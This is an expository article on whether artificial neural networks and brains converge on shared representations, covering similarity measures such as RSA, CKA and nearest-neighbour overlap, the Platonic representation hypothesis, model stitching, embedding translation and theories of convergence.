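# Universality of learned representations in artificial networks and brains, and the "evolution in silico" argument

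## What is compared when two networks, or a network and a brain, are called alike

Universality of learned representations is the claim that artificial neural networks of different design and training come to encode their inputs in the same way. In its strong form, the claim covers all capable systems. Two kinds of measurement support it. When researchers compare one image network with another, or an image network with a language network, the patterns of activity resemble each other more than would be expected from their differences in construction. When researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to an animal or a person, the network's activity predicts a good part of the brain's. Some neuroscientists go further and make the "evolution in silico" argument. They reason that if a network trained for some task ends up resembling a brain area, then training many networks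 under different conditions and checking which of them resemble the brain works like rerunning evolution on a computer.

Whether two systems count as alike depends on how similarity is measured. Researchers call the measured similarity between two systems their alignment, a use of the word unrelated to AI safety. They have several ways of measuring it, which discard different information, so the same two systems can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

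### Networks and recordings

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum, for instance the sum itself when it is positive and zero otherwise. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes perception as a collective property spread across many units. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that a layer of units produces in response to it.

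A network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule shape what it becomes. The architecture determines which units connect to which. Most networks arrange their units in layers, and a convolutional network applies the same feature detectors at every position in an image, so a feature it learns to detect in one corner can be detected in the others. The training data are the pictures, sounds or texts that the network receives. The objective is the quantity that training improves, such as accuracy at naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word. The learning rule changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million adjustable parameters. Training usually starts from random parameter values, so two runs produce different networks even when all four choices are the same.

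A researcher can record every weight and every activation in an artificial network, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses. No method records a brain this completely, and the two main methods miss different information. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by some seconds. It covers the whole human brain without surgery, dividing it into tens to hundreds of thousands of voxels, small blocks of tissue that each pool a very large number of neurons. Electrodes inside the tissue detect the electrical spikes of one or a few neurons with millisecond timing, but only where they are implanted. Implanting them requires surgery, so most such recordings come from animals.

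The inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late stage of the primate visual system that supports object recognition, is the brain area that matters most in this literature. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports electrode-array recordings from two macaques, at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The macaques saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, at varying positions, sizes and angles and against unrelated backgrounds. Each image stayed up for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. The results form a table with a row for each image and a column for each site. A network given the same images yields a similar table, with a column for each unit. Comparing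 the network with the brain means comparing these two tables.

### Behaviour, representation, mechanism

Claims that two networks, or a network and a brain, are alike need to distinguish three levels. The systems may agree in their behaviour (what they output), in the patterns of activity they produce along the way, or in their mechanism (the parts and steps that generate those patterns). Systems with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. For example, two pupils may both answer 391 when asked for 17 times 23, though one multiplied digit by digit and the other noticed that the product equals 20 squared minus 3 squared.

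Two systems can behave alike without having similar representations. Yamins and colleagues tested this with an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model that has perfect access to the category of every image and so makes no mistakes. It predicted IT responses better than chance but significantly worse than their best network did, so IT activity contains a good deal of information besides the object's category. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* treats it as an open question whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour.

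Inferring a shared mechanism from similar representations is harder still. A representation is a record of states at some stage of processing, and more than one procedure can pass through the same states. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, neuroscientists think of the brain's language areas as full of feedback loops, whereas a language model sends data forward from input to output without looping. The two still differ in this way even when their similarity score is high.

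### Five ways to score a match

A network and a brain are hard to compare unit by unit, because nobody knows which unit of the network corresponds to which voxel or electrode. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) described this as a correspondence problem and pointed out that it also arises between two people, between two species and between two recording methods. Each of the usual measures works around this problem. Below, $X$ and $Y$ are the tables of the first and second systems, each with one row for each of the same $n$ stimuli, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the patterns that the two systems produce for stimulus $i$.

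Linear predictivity gets around the problem by fitting. For each recording site, the researcher looks for weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$ such that the weighted sum of the network's unit activations $u_j$,

$$\hat{r} = b + \sum_j w_j u_j,$$

comes as close as possible to the site's response $r$ on a sample of images. The researcher then freezes the weights and predicts the responses to new images. The score is the share of variation in the new responses that the prediction captures, and Yamins and colleagues took the median over all sites in an area. It is usual to repeat the fit for each layer. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the earlier layers of an object-recognition network predicted V4 better and the later layers predicted IT better, which is the order in which the two areas come in the brain.

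Because its weights are unconstrained, plain linear regression gives the same score after any rotation, stretching or other invertible linear mixing of the network's units. It also tests only how well the network predicts the brain area, not the reverse, so a network could predict an area completely and still contain much that the area lacks.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) drops the units and keeps the distances. For every pair of stimuli one computes how far apart the two patterns lie, first in one system and then in the other, and correlates the two lists of distances:

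$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\big(\,d(x_i,x_j),\; d(y_i,y_j)\,\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of images. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) analyse a data set with 92 images, which give 4,186 distances. They recommend a rank correlation for $\rho$ because fMRI may distort the underlying neural distances nonlinearly, so only their order is safe to compare. RSA needs no fitting, so it needs no second set of images. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, it is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. With ranks, it is also unaffected by any other distortion that keeps the distances in order.

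Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought a close relative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), into the study of networks. One subtracts from each column its mean, giving $X_c$ and $Y_c$, and takes the dot product of the patterns for every pair of stimuli as a measure of their similarity. This produces one $n \times n$ table of similarities for each system. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. In its common linear form it equals

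$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X_c^{\top} Y_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top} X_c \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_c^{\top} Y_c \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it alone, but stretching one direction more than another changes it.

Kornblith and colleagues chose those properties deliberately. They argue that training from random weights treats all rotations of a network's activity alike, so the orientation of the axes carries no useful information. How much the activity varies along each direction, relative to the others, is informative because the directions of greatest variation are similar in networks that start from different random weights. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when there are at least as many units as stimuli, a measure unaffected by any invertible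 linear map is useless because it gives all representations, except degenerate ones, the same score. Linear predictivity avoids this problem only because researchers score it on images they left out of the fit.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps less than any of these. For each stimulus $i$ one lists the $k$ stimuli whose patterns lie closest to it in the first system, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and counts how many appear on both lists:

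$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain, the measure ignores exact distances and global arrangement altogether. Two networks could sort animals, tools and buildings into the same tight clusters, place those clusters in quite different positions relative to one another, and still score 1. (Gröger and colleagues also show that raw scores can rise merely because networks are wider or deeper, a separate problem from what each measure leaves out.)

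One-to-one unit matching is the strict option. It asks whether the individual units have the same tuning, that is, the same profile of responses across the stimuli. For two networks with $N$ units each, one searches over all pairings $\pi$ for the one with the highest average correlation:

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{unit } i \text{ of } X,\ \text{unit } \pi(i) \text{ of } Y\big).$$

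This ignores the order of the units and each unit's baseline and scale, but not rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended it to systems of unequal size by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. They found that tuning agrees above chance even in deep layers, in both artificial and biological networks. That result counts against the argument for ignoring rotation, because independently trained networks would not be expected to share the same axes if the axes were arbitrary. A likely explanation is that each unit applies its nonlinear function separately, which distinguishes the units' own axes from rotated ones.

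### A rotation that four of the five measures miss

A small example shows how much the choice of what to compare matters. Network A has two units and responds to three stimuli with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Network B's responses are the same three points rotated by 45 degrees about the origin.

| Stimulus | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
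| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

In both networks, stimuli 1 and 2 are 1.41 apart, and stimulus 3 is at distance 1 from each. The distances are identical across the networks, so RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap all give a perfect score of 1. Linear predictivity is also perfect, because B's first unit is 0.71 times A's first unit minus 0.71 times A's second, and B's second unit is 0.71 times the sum of A's two units.

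Yet no unit of B is tuned like a unit of A. A's first unit responds equally to stimuli 1 and 3 and not at all to 2. Neither of B's units does that; one of them goes negative for stimulus 2, and the other responds to everything. The best one-to-one pairing yields correlations of 0.87 and 0.50, an average of 0.68 where a true copy would score 1. (With only three stimuli even badly matched units correlate fairly well, so the gap here understates what a larger set could reveal.)

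Stretching has the opposite effect. Multiplying the output of A's first unit by ten, while leaving the second unchanged, preserves each unit's tuning, so one-to-one matching and linear predictivity both still give 1. But CKA falls to 0.80, and RSA with rank correlation to 0.87, because the distances now depend almost entirely on the first unit. None of the five measures is neutral, since choosing one means deciding which differences count. A network reported to "share the geometry" of IT may have no single units that resemble single neurons there.

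### The noise ceiling

Brain data, unlike data from networks, are noisy. A monkey's neurons fire differently each time it sees the same image, so even a perfect model of a brain area would fail to predict single responses exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could reach given this noise.

For linear predictivity, researchers estimate the ceiling by showing the same stimuli repeatedly. Suppose only 60% of the variation in a site's responses is reproducible. A model that captures 30% of the total variation has then captured half of the reproducible part, and researchers report that half. For RSA, Nili and colleagues bracket the ceiling between two estimates. The upper estimate correlates each person's table of distances with the group average, and is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. The lower estimate leaves the person out of the average, and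 is too low because the remaining data are limited. They advise improving the model if it falls short of the bracket, and improving the measurements if the model reaches a ceiling far below 1. A model that reaches the ceiling of a noisy experiment has therefore passed a weaker test than "explains all the explainable variance" might suggest.

Different measures can still disagree when each is judged against its ceiling. Yamins and colleagues found that their best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variation at the typical IT site. But when they computed a table of distances from the network's fitted predictions and compared it with the table for IT, the match came close to the ceiling. They suggest that the variation the network missed at individual sites may not matter for recognising objects. Another possible explanation is that distances summed over many sites average out errors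 that show up in a site-by-site score.

### From edge detectors to object recognition

The first striking match between a learned code and a brain was with the primary visual cortex, the earliest stage of vision in the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons there respond to edges of particular orientations in cats. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called sparse coding, in which a program learns to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as sums of features, with a penalty for using many features at once. The program had no labels or neural data, but it learned localised, oriented edges much like those the neurons prefer. Simon and colleagues list this result among the cases where artificial and biological networks have similar representations, but add that the extent of the correspondence remains controversial.

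Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) later compared networks with each other in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks of the same architecture on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The four named objects almost equally well, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then paired the units of one network with those of another by correlation. In the first layer the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features turned up in both networks and others in only one. Agreement was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Part of the mismatch looked like the rotation problem on a small scale. Groups of units in the two networks covered the same subspace without any single unit having an exact partner, as if one network used six units to describe faces and the other five. These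 results support the universality of subspaces but are evidence against the universality of individual units.

Yamins and colleagues had by then generated thousands of candidate networks from one broad family of layered, convolutional designs and measured how well each one sorted objects into categories and how well it predicted responses in IT. The two measures correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks drawn at random, and at 0.78 among 2,043 networks that a search procedure had optimised for categorisation without using neural data. They then built a larger network for object recognition, which explained 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly double the score of the best earlier model. Its second-to-last layer explained 51.7% in V4, an area whose responses depend little on object category, which makes it harder to attribute the whole match to the network's having learned the categories.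 The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told The Transmitter that she finds such likeness astonishing, because nothing forced a computer program and a product of natural selection to arrive at similar solutions.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that task performance and a layered architecture together produce IT-like activity, and that neither is enough alone. They described IT as the product of an evolutionary or developmental process that selected for recognition. Their model left half of the explainable variation at a typical site unexplained, and the correlation between performance and prediction held within a single family of designs, so the reason for the match remained open to dispute. Four views have since formed. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, whatever their data and design.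 Defenders of optimisation explanations treat a match as evidence about the tasks and constraints that shaped the brain, to be tested by training networks under other constraints. A more modest view is that likeness depends on shared circumstances and goals, and should fade where these differ. Sceptics doubt that a high score on any of these measures is much evidence that a network and a brain work by the same mechanism.

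## The view that capable networks converge on one representation of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, trained on different data and different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows. A photograph and a sentence can both record the same event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough should end up with a representation of what produced it. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says a language model and a vision model would agree because "they're both shadows of the same world."

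The hypothesis combines two claims. The first, called the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, is that networks that perform well all represent their inputs in the same way, while weak networks each represent them differently. The second, the Platonic claim, is that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the world outside the training data. The first could be true without the second, because networks trained on the same pictures might become alike by learning the quirks of that collection. Agreement between networks trained on different collections is better evidence for the Platonic claim, and agreement between a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text is better still.

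### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues first tested vision networks alone. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each of 78 networks could handle, and measured alignment between the networks on 1,000 photographs of places by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. Networks that handled more tasks were more closely aligned with each other. But 56 of the 78 had learned from special collections of realistic and synthetic images, so the most capable networks probably also had the most similar training data, and either capability or similar data could explain the trend.

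The test across pictures and text used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Five vision networks received the images and 11 language models received the captions. For each pair of networks, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Overlap rose steadily with the language models' ability to predict text, and it was also higher for more capable vision networks. Language models that overlapped more with one vision network, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

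The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for random lists. This is far above chance but far from complete overlap, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They also report that CKA showed only a very weak trend. They defend the neighbour measure by arguing that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of the agreement remains on larger sets of images.

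### Exchanging parts and matching units

A similarity score shows whether two representations have the same arrangement. Model stitching tests whether one can stand in for the other. The researcher cuts network $f$ after some layer and feeds its activity through a small trained connector $h$ into the later layers of network $g$:

$$F(x) = g_{\text{late}}\big(h(f_{\text{early}}(x))\big).$$

If $F$ performs nearly as well as $g$ did, the two representations are compatible up to the transformation $h$. The connector $h$ has to be weak, or it could compute what the missing layers would have computed. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) uses connectors of very low capacity and measures the "stitching penalty", the error that stitching adds.

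Huh and colleagues collect several such results. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined a network trained to name objects to one trained to recognise places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained on labels. Luca Moschella and colleagues joined networks without a trained connector by describing each input through its similarities to a set of reference inputs, which let an encoder for English text work with a decoder trained on French. Jack Merullo and colleagues got good image captions and answers to questions about pictures by connecting a vision network to a language model with a single linear map.

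Stitching can also succeed when the two representations are not alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed late layers of small image networks into much earlier layers of other networks, and accuracy stayed high. A late layer should not resemble an early one, so they suspect that the connector finds some other activity that still produces the right answers. A good stitch therefore shows that $g$ can use the information in $f$, but it is weaker evidence that $f$ and $g$ already arranged that information alike.

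Other researchers look for agreement between individual units. The hypothesis does not require this, since nearest-neighbour overlap is unaffected by rotation. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues ran 1,600 generated images through several vision networks and correlated the units of one network with those of another. They kept a pair only when each unit was among the other's five closest matches. These "Rosetta neurons" respond to the same things, such as edges or faces, in networks with different designs and tasks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples from matched groups of language models, ranging from about 400 million to 12–14 billion parameters. But the procedure selects the best matches, so most units could still have no match at all. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Rosetta Neurons*, thinks the Platonic hypothesis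 is wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions carried much the same information by design, whereas most of what the world contains is hard to translate from one form to another.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues in this field proposed a universality hypothesis, that different networks learn the same features and connect them into the same small circuits. The clearest cases come from the first layers of image networks, which tend to converge on edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors. In *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, Guth and Ménard find that networks trained on different image collections also have similar weight statistics.

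*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, separates the claim that models come to run the same algorithms, possibly in different internal codes, from the claim that the codes themselves converge. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the first claim. The second matters for interpretability because, if it is true, a detailed finding about one model should carry over more readily to the next. Similarity may also depend on the stage of processing. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the CKA between language models was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 after it, which suggests that they are similar mainly in how they encode their input.

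### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Perhaps the most demanding test so far concerns text embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into one vector, with similar meanings close together, but two such models give the same passage unrelated coordinates. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without using any passage that both models had encoded. Their conjecture is that the models' common structure can be learned and used, so they call it the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But it is narrower than the original hypothesis in that it covers only networks with the same objective and the same kind of data.

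Their method, vec2vec, trains a small network that maps vectors from either model into a common space and out again. The training enforces four requirements:

- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back out to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return to where it started.
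- Similarities between pairs of vectors should survive the translation.

Each model produced vectors for a million passages, and the two sets of passages did not overlap. The procedure uses no information about which vectors correspond, so it can work only if the two clouds of points have nearly the same shape.

For many pairs of models it does work. Given 8,192 new passages, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector lay closer to the target model's own vector for that passage than to any other. Between models built on different base networks, the answer was yes for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair. Untranslated vectors did no better than guessing. (Models built on the same base network mostly matched without any translation, so those pairs are little evidence of convergence.)

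The results are much weaker outside everyday text. On medical records, translators trained on Wikipedia questions and answers found the right vector for 1% to 60% of passages, depending on the base networks. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, success ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. They regard their results as a lower bound, which is fair because a failed translation may be due to a flaw in the translator. But the successes come from models that all learned from text, so they support the Anna Karenina scenario more than a representation common to text and vision.

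Later work uses simpler maps. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations. Koepke and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Gupta and colleagues in which an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) links independently trained image-text models. If an orthogonal map is enough to align two spaces, they have the same geometry. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tests such maps between different people's fMRI responses.

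### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why networks would converge.

The first argument for convergence is that each added task can only shrink the set of acceptable representations, because a representation that suits ten tasks must also suit any five of them. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. Predicting the next word in any text amounts to a very large number of tasks.

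The second reason is capacity. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to form it and will instead learn the closest approximation it can, which depends on its design. Larger networks of different designs can all form the best representation, so they converge on it.

The third proposed reason for convergence is a preference for simplicity. A billion-parameter network could fit its data in many contrived ways, but training favours simple fits. This preference comes partly from deliberate penalties, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and partly from the training process itself. Huh and colleagues suggest that it is stronger in larger networks.

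The capacity argument assumes from the start that there is a single optimum. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects to universality in general on these grounds, arguing that it presupposes one goal that every system is optimising and implies that all remaining differences between systems are noise.

The argument from tasks has a gap of its own, because tasks constrain what a network outputs and leave much of its internal code free. Take a network with two linear layers, which multiplies its input by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $T$,

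$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 T)(T^{-1} W_1),$$

so the altered network gives identical outputs on every task, however many there are, while the distances in its middle layer can be quite different. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, use this freedom to show that almost all perfect solutions of a deep linear network fail to align with one another. Something in the training has to choose among them. That leaves the third cause, or something like it, with most of the work to do.

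Huh and colleagues also mention that networks may be alike because of the choices developers make. Developers often want systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Both preferences would make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. Huh and colleagues don't expect all systems to converge. For example, one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little.

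### The proof sketch

Huh and colleagues use an idealised case to describe what networks might be converging on. In this case, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and a sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a sentence. The same event always gives the same observation, and different events always give different observations.

Now count how often two observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time, and write $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ for the probability of drawing them as a nearby pair. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this with chance:

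$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If dogs and leads each make up 10% of observations, they would form 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they actually form 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. Unrelated things have a PMI of zero, and things that appear together less often than chance would predict have a negative PMI.

The learner in the proof is contrastive, which means that it receives pairs of observations and has to tell real neighbours from pairs drawn at random. It assigns each observation a vector $f(a)$ and uses the dot product $f(a)\cdot f(b)$ as its log-odds that the pair is real. If a fraction $p$ of the training pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives the best possible log-odds:

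$$\log\frac{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A learner that reaches this optimum has therefore encoded co-occurrence. The similarity of any two of its vectors equals their PMI plus a constant.

The one-to-one sensors do the rest. If each event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, then counting which images occur together gives the same numbers as counting which sentences do, because both are counts of the events. An image learner $f_X$ and a text learner $f_Y$ must then satisfy

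$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) - c_X \;=\; K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) \;=\; f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b) - c_Y,$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the events themselves. The constants cancel when one computes the distance between two vectors, so the two learners place every pair of events equally far apart. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap would all be 1.

As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues made a map of colours from how often pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs, and other maps from how two language models represent 20 colour words. All the maps roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. The test was small, with only 20 colours, and colour is a favourable case because people name the colours they see.

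### Where the assumptions could fail

The one-to-one assumption is the least realistic. Touch conveys a thing's shape but not its colour. A caption can't describe everything visible in a total solar eclipse, nor can an image plainly express a belief in the freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept this and make a weaker claim, that alignment can rise only as far as the information the two sources share. To test it, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at various lengths, and longer captions aligned better with the images.

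The proof also assumes that both learners draw on the same events at the same rates. A photo archive and a library do not meet this condition, because people write about what they think is worth mentioning and leave out much of what a camera records. Even perfect learners would therefore arrive at different tables of pointwise mutual information.

A third difficulty is that dot products can reproduce a PMI table exactly only if the table, after adding a constant, is positive semi-definite, as every table of dot products is. Huh and colleagues prove that this holds in a sufficiently "smooth" world, but their condition requires that no two different events co-occur more often than chance, and that the rates for all pairs fall within a band that narrows as the number of events grows. Dogs and leads would violate it because they appear together more often than chance. Huh and colleagues call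 the condition somewhat strict and reasonably point out that networks could converge without an exact fit, but the theorem then doesn't cover the realistic case.

Many networks are not contrastive learners. A classifier trained on labels, for example, minimises a different error. For predictive training, Huh and colleagues rely on separate findings that it also captures co-occurrence.

Critics also question what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that representations cannot converge to the underlying reality in the proof, because that reality is not itself a representation. A defender can answer that the PMI table is a pattern of similarities, which the similarities within a network can approach. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on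 what the Platonic object is.

### Deriving convergence from symmetry and from training

Other theorists try to derive convergence without assuming anything about a common reality, for example from symmetry. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) consider networks whose output must stay the same when the input undergoes any of a group of transformations. For example, the input might be a pattern on a ring, and the output must not change when the pattern slides round by any number of steps. Sliding the input forward has the same effect as sliding the weights back, so the slid weights must compute the same function as the originals. In the networks that the theorem covers, two sets of weights of equal size that compute the same function can differ only by a phase factor in each unit. Sliding can therefore change each unit's weights only in phase, which means that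 they must form a sinusoidal wave, whatever the training data and starting weights were.

This would help explain why wave-like filters appear in so many image networks and in the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice. The theorem applies to finite groups and certain types of network. Its waves extend across the whole input, so it doesn't explain why the edge detectors in brains and early network layers are confined to small patches. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) looks for symmetry in the statistics of text instead.

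A second route follows the course of training. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, model how the internal representations of two inputs move apart or together as a network learns, treating the network as flexible enough to act like any smooth function. Two fitted constants stand in for the whole architecture. With those constants set, the theory matched the learning curves of a 20-layer network and of variants with other connections and nonlinearities. When the starting weights are small, the final distance $d$ between the two representations obeys

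$$d^2 \approx C\,\lVert x_2 - x_1\rVert\,\lVert y_2 - y_1\rVert,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the required outputs, and $C$ depends on the fitted constants. The random start has dropped out, so separate runs should agree. With large starting weights it does not drop out, and the final distance depends partly on chance. The theory covers two inputs in isolation, and for a pair of handwritten digits within a full data set the match was only qualitative.

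Ziyin and Chuang prove the most complete convergence in the most restricted setting, deep linear networks. The networks may differ in depth, width and starting weights, and each may receive its own invertible linear transformation of the same data. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates the error from small random batches and moves in finite steps, so it acts as if it were also penalising large gradients. This slight penalty selects the same geometry for every network from the infinitely many equivalent solutions that the matrix $T$ allows. Any layer of one network then matches any layer of another up to rotation and scale. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports this match in pairs of six-layer networks trained on transformed images of digits.

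This mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so they do not differ in capacity, in the tasks they can handle or in the simplicity of that function. Weight decay, which Huh and colleagues list as a source of helpful simplicity, destroys the perfect alignment in this model. The perfect alignment is also lost when each network is given features that the other lacks, or when training stops short of the best solution.

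Simon and colleagues also point to identifiability theory, which shows that, for several common objectives, networks at the global optimum must converge if the data arise in a suitable way. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) considers abstract machines that could serve as a network's model of the world and examines what structure all machines with the same behaviour share.

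The two theories of training explain why networks trained on the same task would form similar representations despite differences in architecture or starting weights, but they give no reason to expect this of networks trained on different tasks, as the Platonic hypothesis also claims. In van Rossem and Saxe's formula, two inputs that require the same output get the same representation, however different they are, so a network trained on another task would arrange the same inputs differently. Ziyin and Chuang likewise find that the common representation survives a transformation of the inputs but not of the required outputs.

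## Evidence that the dimensions networks share are the ones brains share

The representations of two networks can be partly shared. To find the shared part, researchers can break each representation into dimensions, the separate directions along which its activity varies. They can then check whether each dimension recurs in other networks and whether it also appears in the brain. A dimension that recurs in many networks is called universal. If the universal dimensions are also the ones that match the brain, the match is weak evidence about which task or architecture shaped the brain, because networks with many tasks and architectures would match it equally well.

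### Scoring one dimension at a time

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) scored more than 200,000 dimensions in this way, using three sets of trained networks. The first contained 20 copies of the same design that started from different random weights. The second contained 19 designs, all trained to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The third contained nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles made from images.

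For every layer they kept only the strongest response of each feature anywhere in the image, which discards information about position. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's units with directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activity varies along them. Each of these principal components counts as one dimension $d$. Its universality is

$$U_d = \operatorname{median}_m \; r_{d,m},$$

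where $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between the dimension's real values on new images and the values predicted by a weighted sum of the units of another network $m$. To get the dimension's brain similarity, Chen and Bonner put the fMRI responses of one person in place of network $m$, and averaged the result over eight people. The people had all seen the same 872 photographs, and each contributed about 15,000 voxels from the visual cortex.

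This analysis scores each network dimension by how well brain activity predicts it, so any dimension that the brain lacks gets a low score. Linear predictivity usually works in the other direction, predicting brain activity from the network.

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain. A small group scored high on both. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 for networks with different starting weights, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different tasks. Hardly any dimensions matched the brain while being confined to a few networks. If one task or architecture were responsible for the match, it should have produced more dimensions of this kind.

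However, the sets of networks varied in limited ways. The networks trained on different tasks all had the same architecture, those with different architectures were all trained on the same task, and both sets were trained on ImageNet. Chen and Bonner ran a preliminary check on four networks trained on different image collections, including one of faces and one of places. These networks also shared some dimensions, which were again the most brain-like, but four networks are too few to establish how much the shared dimensions depend on the training images.

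### Ten dimensions are enough for RSA

Chen and Bonner then tested how much a standard comparison with the brain depends on universal dimensions. They used half of the 872 images to pick each network's best layer, and the other half to compare that layer with the visual cortex by RSA. They repeated the comparison after rebuilding the network's activity from only its ten most universal dimensions, and then from five. The scores barely fell, and in all three sets of trained networks they rose slightly.

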